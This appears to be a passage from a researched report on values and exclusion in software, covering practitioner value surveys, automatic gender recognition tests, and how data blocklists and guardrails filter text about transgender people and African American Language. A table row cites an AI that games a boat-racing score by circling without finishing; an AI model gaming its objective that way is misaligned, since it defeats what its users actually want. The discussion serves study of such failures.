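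### Whether builders' priorities differ

Jakesch and colleagues tested whether people who build AI have different priorities from the public. They surveyed 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (online workers of the kind who label training data) and 175 people who work with AI. Removing those who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140. Participants chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. They also rated values in four situations, such as a bank using AI to screen loan applicants, and said which value should win when two conflicted.

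On average, AI practitioners rated the values as less important than the public did, especially privacy, safety and performance, but they were more likely to put fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity among their top five. In the representative sample of the public, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers' priorities were close to the public's, although they selected accountability less often. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public was almost evenly split between the two.

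Women rated all seven of the values tested in specific situations as more important than men did. Black respondents rated privacy, safety, performance and fairness higher than white respondents did. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the representative sample, while Black people made up 2.2% of the practitioners and 15% of the sample. This underrepresentation explained only about 15% of the difference between the practitioners' ratings and the sample's higher ratings. Hiring a more representative workforce might therefore narrow the gap, but there is no reason to expect from these figures that it would close it.

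Politics mattered more for fairness. About half the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with about a quarter of the public, and this gap explained 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. People who reported experiencing discrimination did not rate fairness as more important than other people did. The survey found no statistically significant difference in importance ratings for gender-diverse respondents, but a sample of this size probably included too few of them to reveal one.

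These results support, with some reservations, the claim that builders' priorities differ from other people's. Most of the practitioners volunteered through Twitter, so they may not be typical of the industry. The statistical model explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in importance ratings, so people within each group disagreed a great deal. And a company that replaced its engineers' priorities with the public's might give less weight to fairness to minorities.

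Women farmers in Bangladesh are much further from the people who usually design software. Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Bangladeshi Female Farmers' Values for Agriculture Mobile Applications Development*, surveyed 193 of them. The women read 40 short descriptions of people with different goals and rated how similar each person was to them. The researchers subtracted each woman's average rating from her rating of each value, so that someone who rated everything highly would not appear to prioritise everything. Conformity ranked highest (0.57 above average), followed by security (0.49 above). Hedonism (0.77 below) and power (1.25 below) ranked lowest.

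Even if these farmers care less about pleasure than about security, a later study by some of the same researchers suggests that their apps should still be enjoyable. In *Human Values in Mobile App Development*, Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 people who had worked on Bangladeshi farming apps and held focus groups with 20 women farmers. The participants named 22 values that the apps should reflect. The existing apps reflected 15, including accuracy and independence, and ignored or violated seven, including accessibility and pleasure.

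The farmers' values also differed among themselves. Shams, Shahin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating End-Users' Values in Agriculture Mobile Applications Development*, reanalysed the survey and found that the region a woman lived in affected how she rated hedonism, achievement and tradition, while household income affected how she rated power and security. All the women had received smartphones and training through a project run by the charity Oxfam, so they can't be taken to represent women farmers across Bangladesh. Without a matching sample of app developers, the survey also can't show how much the two groups' values differed.

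### Who bears the conflict

Builders' priorities can differ from other people's without the resulting conflicts falling hardest on those absent from design. The farming apps are mixed evidence. They failed on seven of the 22 values but reflected the other 15, even though the researchers describe their users as marginalised and vulnerable. None of these studies compares how often software conflicts with the values of groups that took part in its design and groups that did not.

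Shams and colleagues make a more limited argument about severity. They cite a study of 36 menstruation-tracking apps, 22 of which shared users' personal details with Facebook without consent. They argue that such a breach can damage a woman's mental health and family life in a conservative society where menstruation is taboo. This is plausible, though they did not measure the harm. The same reasoning applies to an app that displays a user's former name. Most users would hardly notice, but a transgender person could lose their job if their employer saw it.

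Such conflicts may also last longer, because complaints can correct developers' wrong priorities only if the people affected are able to complain. App reviews come from people who have installed the app. A traveller flagged by an airport scanner has nowhere to post a review, and Obie and colleagues' program can detect violations only in English. A small group also makes few complaints, so a team that fixes the most common problems first may never reach that group's problems.

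### Profit as a rival explanation

Some people will think this account is too kind to companies. Perera and colleagues report that air fares rose sixfold after an evacuation order during Hurricane Irma, because software set prices by supply and demand. They suggest that nobody had thought enough about compassion. A simpler explanation is that high prices made money. Likewise, the company whose customers couldn't cancel their subscriptions presumably knew that people dislike paying for things they don't want. If commercial incentives cause the conflict, companies will learn nothing new by asking users about their values.

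Obie and colleagues partly agree, listing profit-seeking and cost-cutting among the causes of value violations, along with misunderstood requirements and bugs. But profit can't explain what happened in San Francisco, where a public body wanted integrated schools and did not get them. Incentives and ignorance can also reinforce each other. A company has little reason to find out what a group needs if that group brings in little revenue, so the company's ignorance may be sincere but have a commercial cause.

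A defender of the four-step argument could reply that it already covers profit, because profit is what the client values. That saves the argument but weakens the case for the methods built on it. Interviews and workshops can correct ignorance, but they do much less about a company that understands its users and earns more by ignoring them. Laws, fines or public pressure seem more promising in that case. Instagram, for example, banned graphic images of self-harm after public outrage over the death of a British teenager. A rough way to distinguish ignorance from the pursuit of profit is to see what an organisation does once someone has told it about the problem.

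### Other senses of misalignment

AI safety researchers often call an AI system misaligned when it fails to do what somebody wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things one might try to align an AI with and shows how each can go wrong or fall short.

| Aligned with | What the AI does | Why that may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | An AI trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race |
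| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | People with addictions choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest |
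| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about morality and about who should decide |

Most of this list concerns one person and one AI, but the conflicts that VSD deals with often involve somebody else, who never gave the system an instruction. The Detroit scanner worked as designed, so one that followed its makers' intentions more closely would still have flagged Costanza-Chock. The school algorithm carried out its instructions exactly but defeated the district's aim of integration, so better alignment with the district's intentions might have helped.

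Gabriel also raises a difficulty with resolving such conflicts by asking people what they want. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he notes that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less because they have adapted to their situation. The Bangladeshi women farmers, who live in what Shams and colleagues call a male-dominated conservative society, put conformity first and power last. The survey can't show whether they would rank these values the same way if they had more freedom. A developer who takes the answers at face value may build an app that helps to keep the women's opportunities limited, while one who dismisses the answers as adaptation is again relying on a developer's values.

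## What exclusion is, and how a male-or-female field produces it

Asking people what they value, or waiting for them to complain, works only if a system's makers know that those people exist. A field that allows only "male" and "female" can keep the makers from finding out. Whether this counts as bias depends on the definition, and the usual starting point is the one Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996).

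### Bias in computer systems

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair if the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Their example is software that advises a lender. Turning down people who consistently fail to pay their bills is reasonable, but giving poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames is not, because a surname is irrelevant to whether they deserve credit.

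Both conditions have to hold. Suppose a random glitch corrupts one applicant's credit record, and the applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. The resulting bad rating is unfair to her, but the glitch was no more likely to hit her or people like her than anyone else, so the software is unreliable but not biased. The Patriot missile system, which the United States used in the 1991 Gulf War, had a systematic error. Because of a fault involving its internal clock, it predicted the position of incoming Scud missiles less accurately the longer it ran. Friedman and Nissenbaum trace the deaths of at least 28 Americans to this error, but they don't count it as bias because it involved no unfairness between people.

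They also sort bias by where it comes from. Preexisting bias is already present in society or in the designers' attitudes, as when educational software appeals more to boys than to girls because its makers share assumptions about gender. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. If a travel agent's screen is too small to show every flight, the airlines that the software lists first have an advantage. Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their society change. The system that matches American medical graduates with hospitals dates from a time when few of them were married to each other, and it put couples at a disadvantage as more women became doctors.

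A male-or-female field can have any of these origins. A clerk may copy the two options from an old paper form without thinking. A programmer may store gender as a single bit, which can only be 0 or 1. Or nobody may have updated the form as people changed, as with the 1985 form described earlier. *Queering the ethics of AI* (Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri, 2024) suggests that engineers are especially drawn to such pairs because they are used to two-answer questions, such as whether a light is on or off. That may be part of the reason, but paper forms had two boxes long before anyone computerised them.

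### Exclusion and other kinds of unfairness

Exclusion means that a system's categories, data, objective or design process leave a group out, so that the system cannot serve the group properly. A field that offers only "male" and "female" leaves non-binary people out of the categories. It helps to distinguish exclusion from the other problems that often accompany it, because they need different fixes.

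One of those problems is a higher error rate, as when a gender classifier often labels dark-skinned women "male". The correct label is available to the classifier, so more varied training data might reduce these errors. But no amount of data will enable a classifier whose only outputs are "male" and "female" to correctly label someone who is neither a man nor a woman.

Stereotyping can occur even when every gender label is correct. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, found that commercial software often gave photos of women descriptive labels such as "pretty", which photos of men rarely received. A woman can object to being described this way even if the software correctly labels her "woman".

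Unequal allocation concerns who gets a good, such as a job, a loan or a cheaper ticket. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* describes ticket machines in Berlin that used gender recognition in 2019 to give women a discount for International Women's Day. If a machine misclassified a transgender woman as a man, she would pay more. A non-binary passenger would be mislabelled either way, and would get the discount only if the label was "female".

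Exclusion of this kind is always systematic, but showing that it is unfair takes a separate argument. For example, software for a maternity ward wrongs nobody by having no field for prostate examinations. The makers of a gender field have to ask what people lose by being left out and whether there is a good reason to leave them out. People who disagree about gender categories will answer differently.

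### What an average hides

Suppose that 0.5% of a system's users are non-binary, and that a classifier with two outputs is right about 99% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

0.995 × 99% + 0.005 × 0% ≈ 98.5%.

The system's accuracy for non-binary users is zero, but this lowers the average by only half a percentage point, which is easy to overlook. In a test on 1,000 people, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.4 points. A team that wants a better average also has little reason to start with this group, because improving accuracy for everyone else from 99% to 99.6% would raise the average by more than classifying every non-binary user correctly.

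Developers may not see the half-point drop. If the test data also record everyone as male or female, an output of "female" for a non-binary person recorded as female counts as correct. Reporting accuracy separately for each group, known as disaggregated evaluation, reveals the failure only if someone has recorded which people are non-binary.

How finely people are divided into groups also matters. *Race and Gender* (Gebru, 2019) recounts a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination. They lost because the company hired women and also hired Black people. But it hired the women as secretaries, a job it did not give to Black people, and the Black people as factory workers, a job for which it did not consider women. Counting women and Black people separately hid the fact that the company had almost no jobs for Black women.

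### How software guesses gender

Automatic gender recognition is software that infers a person's gender from their face, voice, body shape or way of walking. Researchers have worked on it since about 1990 and have proposed using it to choose advertisements, count a shop's customers, speed up searches of face databases and raise an alarm when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom.

*Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes the usual method for classifying faces by gender. The software finds and crops the face, resizes and aligns it, and evens out the lighting. It then extracts features, such as the positions of key points on the face or the texture of the image, and a classifier uses them to assign a label. Developers train the classifier on labelled faces, and the labels are almost always "male" or "female".

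It isn't clear which features determine the result. One study that Scheuerman and colleagues cite found that eyes, lips and cheeks predicted the label best, while Quaresmini and Zanotti cite others that found hair important. Since people put make-up on their eyes, lips and cheeks, software that is supposed to measure anatomy may partly be measuring grooming.

The classifier also cannot output "neither". Some services report a probability for each label, and the two add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5. Scheuerman and colleagues gave one service, Clarifai, a photo of a young woman standing next to a statue. It returned a probability of 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. The two are almost equal, but a program that uses only the higher-scoring label would treat her the same as anyone else labelled female. Several other services, including Microsoft's, gave no probability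 for gender. A close score means only that the picture fits both sets of training photos about equally well, not that the software has detected a non-binary person.

### What researchers assumed

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined how developers of gender recognition understand gender. Keyes reviewed 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading pattern recognition journals and conferences. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% treated it as something a person cannot change, and 60.3% treated it as a matter of physical features. The last figure rose to 82.1% among papers mainly about gender. In one paper, the researchers remarked of a photo labelled "female", "we suspect it is a man in a wig!", without considering that the person might be transgender.

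The binary figure is the most reliable of these because readers can check it against the labels a paper used. The others depend more on interpretation. Keyes counted one paper as treating gender as unchangeable partly because it listed gender with age and race as biological traits, and another reader might not have done so. But most of the papers Keyes left out of the count didn't explain what they meant by gender, so they don't show that a minority of the field had a broader view.

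Keyes also found 12 papers in human-computer interaction that used gender recognition as a research tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned transgender people or any limit to the software's model of gender. One of them compared the software's output with how Twitter users described themselves. The two matched for 82% of the 2,433 users who called themselves something like "wife" or "mom", and for 86% of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dude". A later paper took results of this kind as evidence that the method was reliable.

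Speech research shows much the same pattern. In *Beyond the Binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) read 107 papers on gender or sex from the 2013 to 2023 editions of Interspeech, a large speech technology conference. Of these papers, 86% treated gender as binary and 73.8% did not define it. Twelve were about recognising gender from a voice. Many researchers had little choice about the categories because the recordings they used came with only two labels. Definitions became more common towards the end of the period, but most papers in 2023 still lacked one.

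Voices illustrate why the definition matters. Testosterone during puberty tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal cords, which lowers the voice. This happens to most cisgender men, but also to some transgender women and many non-binary people. Software may detect these effects accurately and still be wrong about a person's gender. Sanchez and colleagues point out that if such software became very good at detecting the sex recorded at birth, it could be used to expose transgender people.

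### Tests of commercial software

The best-known test of gender recognition, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), was about skin colour. It examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 photos, balanced by gender and skin type, and reported results for four groups. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Developers who relied on existing test sets could easily have missed this, because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in the two sets that Buolamwini and Gebru checked had lighter skin.

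Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months, according to Gebru. This quick response suggests that publishing results by group can put pressure on companies. But the new versions still had two outputs. *Gender Shades* used only male and female categories, so it could reveal unequal error rates but not the exclusion of non-binary people.

Scheuerman and colleagues tested for that a year later. They first examined ten commercial services, and every one that classified gender used exactly two values, though Clarifai claimed to classify "gender appearance" as masculine or feminine. They then collected 2,450 Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used for their own pictures, and ran them through four of the services. The table gives the share each service classified correctly.

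| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% | 0% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The researchers inferred the zeros in the last column from the design rather than measuring them, since no output could have been right. The figures for transgender men and women are ordinary error rates, which better training data might improve. An average over all seven hashtags would be about 50%, far below anything a company would report, because transgender and non-binary people make up a much larger share of this collection than of the population.

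A hashtag is an imperfect guide to gender. Some of the people who used #man are probably transgender, and some who used #transman may also be non-binary. People who post a picture under #transman may look different, on average, from transgender men who don't. The researchers also removed blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces, which made the test easier. The gap of about 27 percentage points between #man and #transman is too large to be due to chance, but 70.5% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy for transgender men in general.

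Microsoft's service classified a bearded transgender man as female in a photo where he was holding a syringe, apparently for testosterone. Another person, who used #agender, wore a T-shirt that read "not cis". Three services classified them as male and one as female. CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) reports that two systems classified Scheuerman, who is a man, differently.

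### What happens to the people classified

To find out when a wrong gender label in a database would matter, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people by phone for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism* (2018). They described possible uses of gender recognition software in marketing, security and robotics, choosing examples that were neither obviously good nor obviously bad. The participants' attitudes were overwhelmingly negative. They doubted that software could recognise something as subjective as gender, and they worried about privacy. The researchers included three people who worked in technology in case they felt differently, but the overall finding covers them too.

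Some participants already put a lot of effort into avoiding misgendering. One described wearing longer clothes or leaning forward to hide his chest. For people in his position, a camera that guesses gender is one more thing to manage, and often they can't see it or dispute its guess. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are among transgender people, and they were mostly reacting to imagined situations, so the study is useful mainly for the reasons they gave.

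Scheuerman and colleagues note, however, that a correct label might please some transgender people. One woman wrote under her selfie that she was having a hard day because of dysphoria, which is distress about one's body or how others perceive one's gender. The software labelled her "lady" and "girl". But all four services misclassified a transgender man who described severe dysphoria, labelling him female. The software cannot predict which users its labels will comfort.

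The stakes are higher when a face check controls access to work. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be*, mentions that Uber's software for verifying drivers removed transgender drivers from the app, which a witness raised at a congressional hearing in 2019. Sharma doesn't say how many drivers lost access. Such software can exclude people even without a gender field, because it compares a new photo with one on file, and a person's face may change too much during a gender transition for the two to match.

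Human review catches a machine's mistakes only if the reviewer has a better idea of the right answer. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman in Australia, joined Giggle, an app for women that used gender recognition to screen new users. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the software classified her as a woman, but a person who reviewed her photo a few months later classified her as a man and blocked her account. She sued. Similarly, Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri write that an officer without suitable training can make a false alarm from an airport scanner more distressing.

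### Where such systems stand now

The products in these tests have changed a good deal, so the accuracy figures from 2018 and 2019 do not describe current software. In 2020 Google removed "man" and "woman" from the labels its image service could return, and IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial analysis software. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features of its face service that inferred gender, age and several other attributes.

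Gender recognition is still in use, however. Quaresmini and Zanotti described it in 2025 as increasingly widespread, with uses in advertising, security and healthcare, though part of their evidence for its commercial spread is a paper from 2020. Chatbots that accept images can also describe the person in a photo as a man or a woman without a dedicated gender classifier. They write free text, so they aren't limited to those two labels, but they still infer gender from appearance.

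The practice is mostly unregulated. Campaigners asked the European Union to ban software that infers gender or sexual orientation. According to Sharma, the final version of the EU's AI Act bans using biometric data to infer sexual orientation, race, religious beliefs and some other characteristics, but not gender identity. Sharma found no significant US federal action on the subject as of 2024.

### More categories

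Adding a missing category is the obvious remedy, and it works fairly well on forms that people fill in themselves. In 2021 people who donated recordings to Common Voice, a public collection of speech, could describe themselves only as female or male. By early 2024 the options were "female/feminine", "male/masculine", "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say", so a non-binary donor could give a true answer.

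But the new list has a flaw if people can pick only one option. A transgender woman is both female and transgender, so she would have to leave one out, and anyone who later counts the women in the collection may miss her. A separate question about being transgender would avoid this, as would letting people tick several boxes. Sanchez and colleagues found a similar mistake in a paper that described its speakers as 34 male, 35 female and 17 transgender.

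Adding gender options to a form also does little if the database behind it is unchanged. Facebook began offering dozens of gender options in 2014, but researchers cited by Scheuerman and colleagues found that it still sorted non-binary users into two categories for advertisers. Anyone checking a system for exclusion needs to trace a user's answer through to where the company uses it.

Adding categories to a face classifier is much harder to defend, although it would at least make a correct answer possible. Keyes acknowledges that people have built systems that include transgender faces, but such systems need photos of transgender people. Hamidi and colleagues report that the makers of one early collection took these photos from people's online videos without their knowledge or consent. Non-binary people also have no particular look. Quaresmini and Zanotti mention that image generators often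 give them purple hair, and a classifier could easily learn an equally silly stereotype. Some people reject all such labels, so no list of categories would cover everyone.

Software that could reliably identify transgender people from photos might be worse than software that failed to, because it would be useful to a government that wanted to persecute them. Scheuerman and colleagues would like systems to represent more genders, but for this reason they warn that teaching a model to recognise transgender people may do more harm than good.

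### Letting users correct the guess

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that the software should guess a user's gender and let the user overrule the guess. They start from how considerate people accept the correction and apologise when they get someone's gender wrong. Software can also accept a correction, though it can't meaningfully apologise.

In their design, a standard image-recognition network classifies the user's face and displays the label. The user has five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". If the user types nothing, the system keeps its label. Users can also agree to let the developers train future versions on their photos and corrections. The network starts with zero accuracy for non-binary people because its training data have only two labels, but the designers hope it will improve as corrections come in.

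Quaresmini and Zanotti also propose that the usefulness of such a system at time t is proportional to A(t)/L(t), where A is the system's accuracy and L is how incomplete its list of labels has become. Both tend to grow, A because of the corrections and L because people's categories change, so the system becomes more useful only if A grows proportionally faster than L. Nobody has tested this, and it isn't obvious how to measure L.

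Two details of the design repeat the kind of exclusion the proposal is meant to correct. If a user types a word that is not on the list, such as "agender", the program ignores it and returns its original guess. If a user doesn't respond within five seconds, perhaps because they read slowly or looked away, the program treats its guess as confirmed, even though they may never have seen it. Both problems are easy to fix, by accepting any answer and by treating silence as "unknown".

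A man might also claim to be a woman to get a discount. Quaresmini and Zanotti answer that nobody should use gender recognition to decide who gets a service or an advantage, so there would be nothing to gain by lying. This strict rule would forbid both Giggle's screening and the Berlin ticket machines. It would still allow uses such as sending a shopper to the men's or women's section of a clothing website, where guessing brings little benefit and a wrong guess does little harm.

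The hardest objection to answer is that the company could ask users their gender. Once a user has typed the answer, the software's guess has added nothing except a risk of insulting them. Quaresmini and Zanotti largely accept that their method makes the software slower and less automatic, and defend this as necessary for fairness. But asking is just as fair and cheaper, and it doesn't require a photo. Their remaining argument is the practical one that companies already use these systems, a complete ban may not be feasible, and a correction step is better than none. The correction step also requires a screen, so a pedestrian classified by an advertising billboard can't correct anything. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge, too, that it may be unjust to make marginalised people do the correcting.

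### Not building the classifier

Keyes argues that designers should not build or use gender recognition at all. On Keyes's view, people are men, women or neither according to what they know about themselves, and the existence of transgender people shows that others can get it wrong. Adding transgender faces to the training data therefore can't make the software inclusive, because it would still assign gender from the outside. Keyes also rejects the reply that every algorithm makes errors and that transgender people are few. Keyes calls it discrimination when the errors fall mostly on one group that already faces similar errors nearly everywhere else.

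Keyes suggests that designers ask whether a product needs to involve gender, and whether gender is what they want to know. Often they want to know something else, as when a company that sells make-up wants to reach people who wear it. CU Boulder reports that Scheuerman and his colleagues would prefer labels such as "long hair" or "make-up" to a gender label. Those labels would also be more accurate for the make-up company. They take more work to use than a choice between two values, though, and they can reintroduce gender, as IBM's label "women's shorts" did.

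It is also unclear how much anyone would lose. Gebru describes how the clothing retailer Urban Outfitters personalised its website by customers' apparent gender, then dropped the idea after complaints. Some shoppers regularly bought clothes from the other section, and others disliked the whole approach. TSA's scanners also turned out not to need their male and female buttons.

Gender recognition software can give a rough count of the men and women in a group. The argument that gender recognition is impossible, which critics sometimes make and Sharma recommends to campaigners, therefore needs some care. The four services in Scheuerman and colleagues' test correctly classified 98% of the photos tagged #man or #woman. Similar software would give a shop a usable estimate of its male and female customers, even though it would misclassify some of them. But it can't establish a particular person's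 gender, and it fails most often for people who already have the most trouble with other people's guesses. That is a strong reason not to let it make decisions about individuals. The better objections to a rough head count are that nobody agreed to it and that non-binary customers disappear from the total.

A more serious drawback of giving up gender recognition is that researchers sometimes need to know people's gender to detect discrimination. For example, they can't tell whether an advertisement for science jobs reaches fewer women than men unless they know which viewers are women. Keyes proposes using the gender people have disclosed, and asking those who haven't disclosed it. This takes longer and yields smaller samples, but it lets researchers study transgender and non-binary people, whom a classifier with only two outputs would hide.

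The Uber drivers needed a quick way to replace the photo on file, and someone at the company who could restore their accounts in the meantime. A ban on gender classifiers would not have helped them, because the software that locked them out checked who they were, not their gender.

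## Who is missing from datasets, filtered out or mislabelled

A company can ask its customers their gender, but the developers of a language model can't ask the millions of people whose writing they train it on. What the model learns about a small group depends on how much its members have written, whether that writing gets past the developers' filters, how labellers judge it and what other people have written about the group.

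### Rare words

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) counted the pronouns in a 2021 copy of English Wikipedia. "He" appeared more than 15 million times and "she" 4.8 million times, while the neopronoun "xe" appeared about 4,500 times and "ze" about 7,400 times. Even these counts overstate how often the neopronouns were used, because "xe" was mostly the name of an organisation and "ze" was mostly a Polish word. "They" was about as common as "she", but it often referred to several people.

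Software learns little about rare pronouns such as "xe". GloVe, a method from 2014, turns each word into a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. When Dev and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia, the closest words to "he" included "his" and "man". The closest to "xe" were strings such as "xa" and "gtx", which would not help a program work out that "xe" refers to a person.

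They also tested BERT, a 2018 model from Google that fills in missing words. In a typical test, Alex went to the hospital for "his" appointment, and BERT had to supply the first word of the next sentence, "___ was feeling sick". The researchers varied the pronoun and used 919 names not strongly associated with either sex. After "his", BERT chose "he" 86% of the time, and after "her" it chose "she" 79% of the time. After "their" it chose "they" only 52% of the time. It never chose "xe" or "ze", even when the first sentence contained a matching form. Dev and colleagues attribute the zeros to BERT's vocabulary, which had no entry for either word because both were rare. BERT therefore could not choose them, much as a gender classifier with only two outputs cannot assign a third gender.

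Today's chatbots learn from far more text than BERT did, so BERT's scores don't describe them. But *Gender trouble in language models*, a later audit from the University of Oxford, found that language models' gender predictions are still mostly "man" or "woman". Some models gave "nonbinary" a lower probability than "windscreen". Most people are not non-binary, so a low probability for the word is not a fault in itself, but a lower probability than a word unrelated to gender is harder to excuse.

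Dev and colleagues also surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. The participants tried out machine translation and software that finds names in a text or works out which words refer to the same person. For each of the three, more than 84% could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people. For example, some non-binary people choose a single letter as their name, but the name finder did not recognise "A Boyd" as a person. A recruitment program that relied on it might reject their CVs. All but two of the participants were white, and the researchers asked about possible harms rather than ones that had happened. The survey is therefore a good source of failures to test for, but it can't show how common they are.

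### Blocklists

Some text about minorities is filtered out before it reaches the model. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a widely used collection of web pages. Its makers discarded every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, including "sex" and "porn". The list was originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting rude searches.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity.

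The researchers then read 50 of the discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Among those with "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and among those with "gay", 36% were. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove. A developer who dropped the list would let in a lot of pornography, and a model might learn the word "lesbian" largely from that. But the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage, and a model would need pages like these to learn non-sexual uses of the word.

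Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested C4's list, three other filters and three guardrails, which are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on web pages from 2024. The table gives the share of sentences mentioning cisgender or transgender people that five of these systems flagged.

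| System | Type | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase slur list | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The slur list is the exception because it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. The other four suggest that text about transgender people can be removed both before training and when somebody uses the chatbot.

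Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so C4's list does not remove 77% of everything written about transgender people. The comparison also doesn't control for topic. If transgender people appear in pornography more often than in other text, a list of sexual words will flag sentences about them more often even when it works as intended.

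Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. One such sentence described a drag queen in a story as a stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower, but it would have to be much lower for the filters to count as accurate.

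### Quality filters

Developers also try to keep well-written pages and discard the rest. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers.

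The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better educated areas. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a one percentage point increase in the average score, and together the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. News sites with a poor record for accuracy scored as well as reliable ones, and the filter gave higher scores to fan fiction than to plays and poetry that had won a Pulitzer Prize.

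The study didn't look at gender minorities, but one of its smaller findings may matter to them. Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about five percentage points lower than similar pieces that didn't. A filter like this would tend to score a news report about transgender people higher than a transgender person's own account.

*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about queer writing. It collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang from film subtitles, Reddit and podcasts, scored them with the filters behind Dolma, another public training corpus, and measured how well a model trained on Dolma predicted them. The model did worse on slang terms that the quality filter had scored low, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and unusual words could be hard for both the filter and the model. If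 the link holds up, people who worry about the loss of queer language should pay more attention to quality filters, even though they sound harmless.

Quality filters can't replace toxicity filters either. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested one that removed 45% of all sentences but only 30.7% of those that other filters had classed as harmful.

### African American Language

Race is a useful comparison because researchers have studied it more. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist removed 42% of pages in this variety, compared with 6.2% in the English associated with white Americans.

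That gap may be partly an artefact of the software, trained on tweets, that Dodge and colleagues used to identify the variety. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers to check its choices. The speakers found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts when the software was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% when it was more than 90% confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of rappers. The 42% may therefore include a lot of junk text that any developer would want to remove.

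The same weakness affects Deas and colleagues' finding that 13 of 16 newer filters were more likely to discard African American Language, since they used the software to choose the web pages for that test. But the blocklist reduced the frequency of all 17 grammatical constructions that a different program checked for. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, though its size remains uncertain.

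Deas and colleagues also examined who had written the texts left in C4 that contained features of African American Language. The native speakers thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to have been written by another native speaker. Most of that 51% looked machine-generated, and some came from companies imitating Black slang in their marketing. About 12% of the pages the software had picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on C4 would thus learn African American Language partly from song lyrics and advertisements.

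The three speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict. The figure is mainly evidence that people from the same community can see the same text very differently, which is a problem for any developer who relies on one person to represent a community.

### Labels

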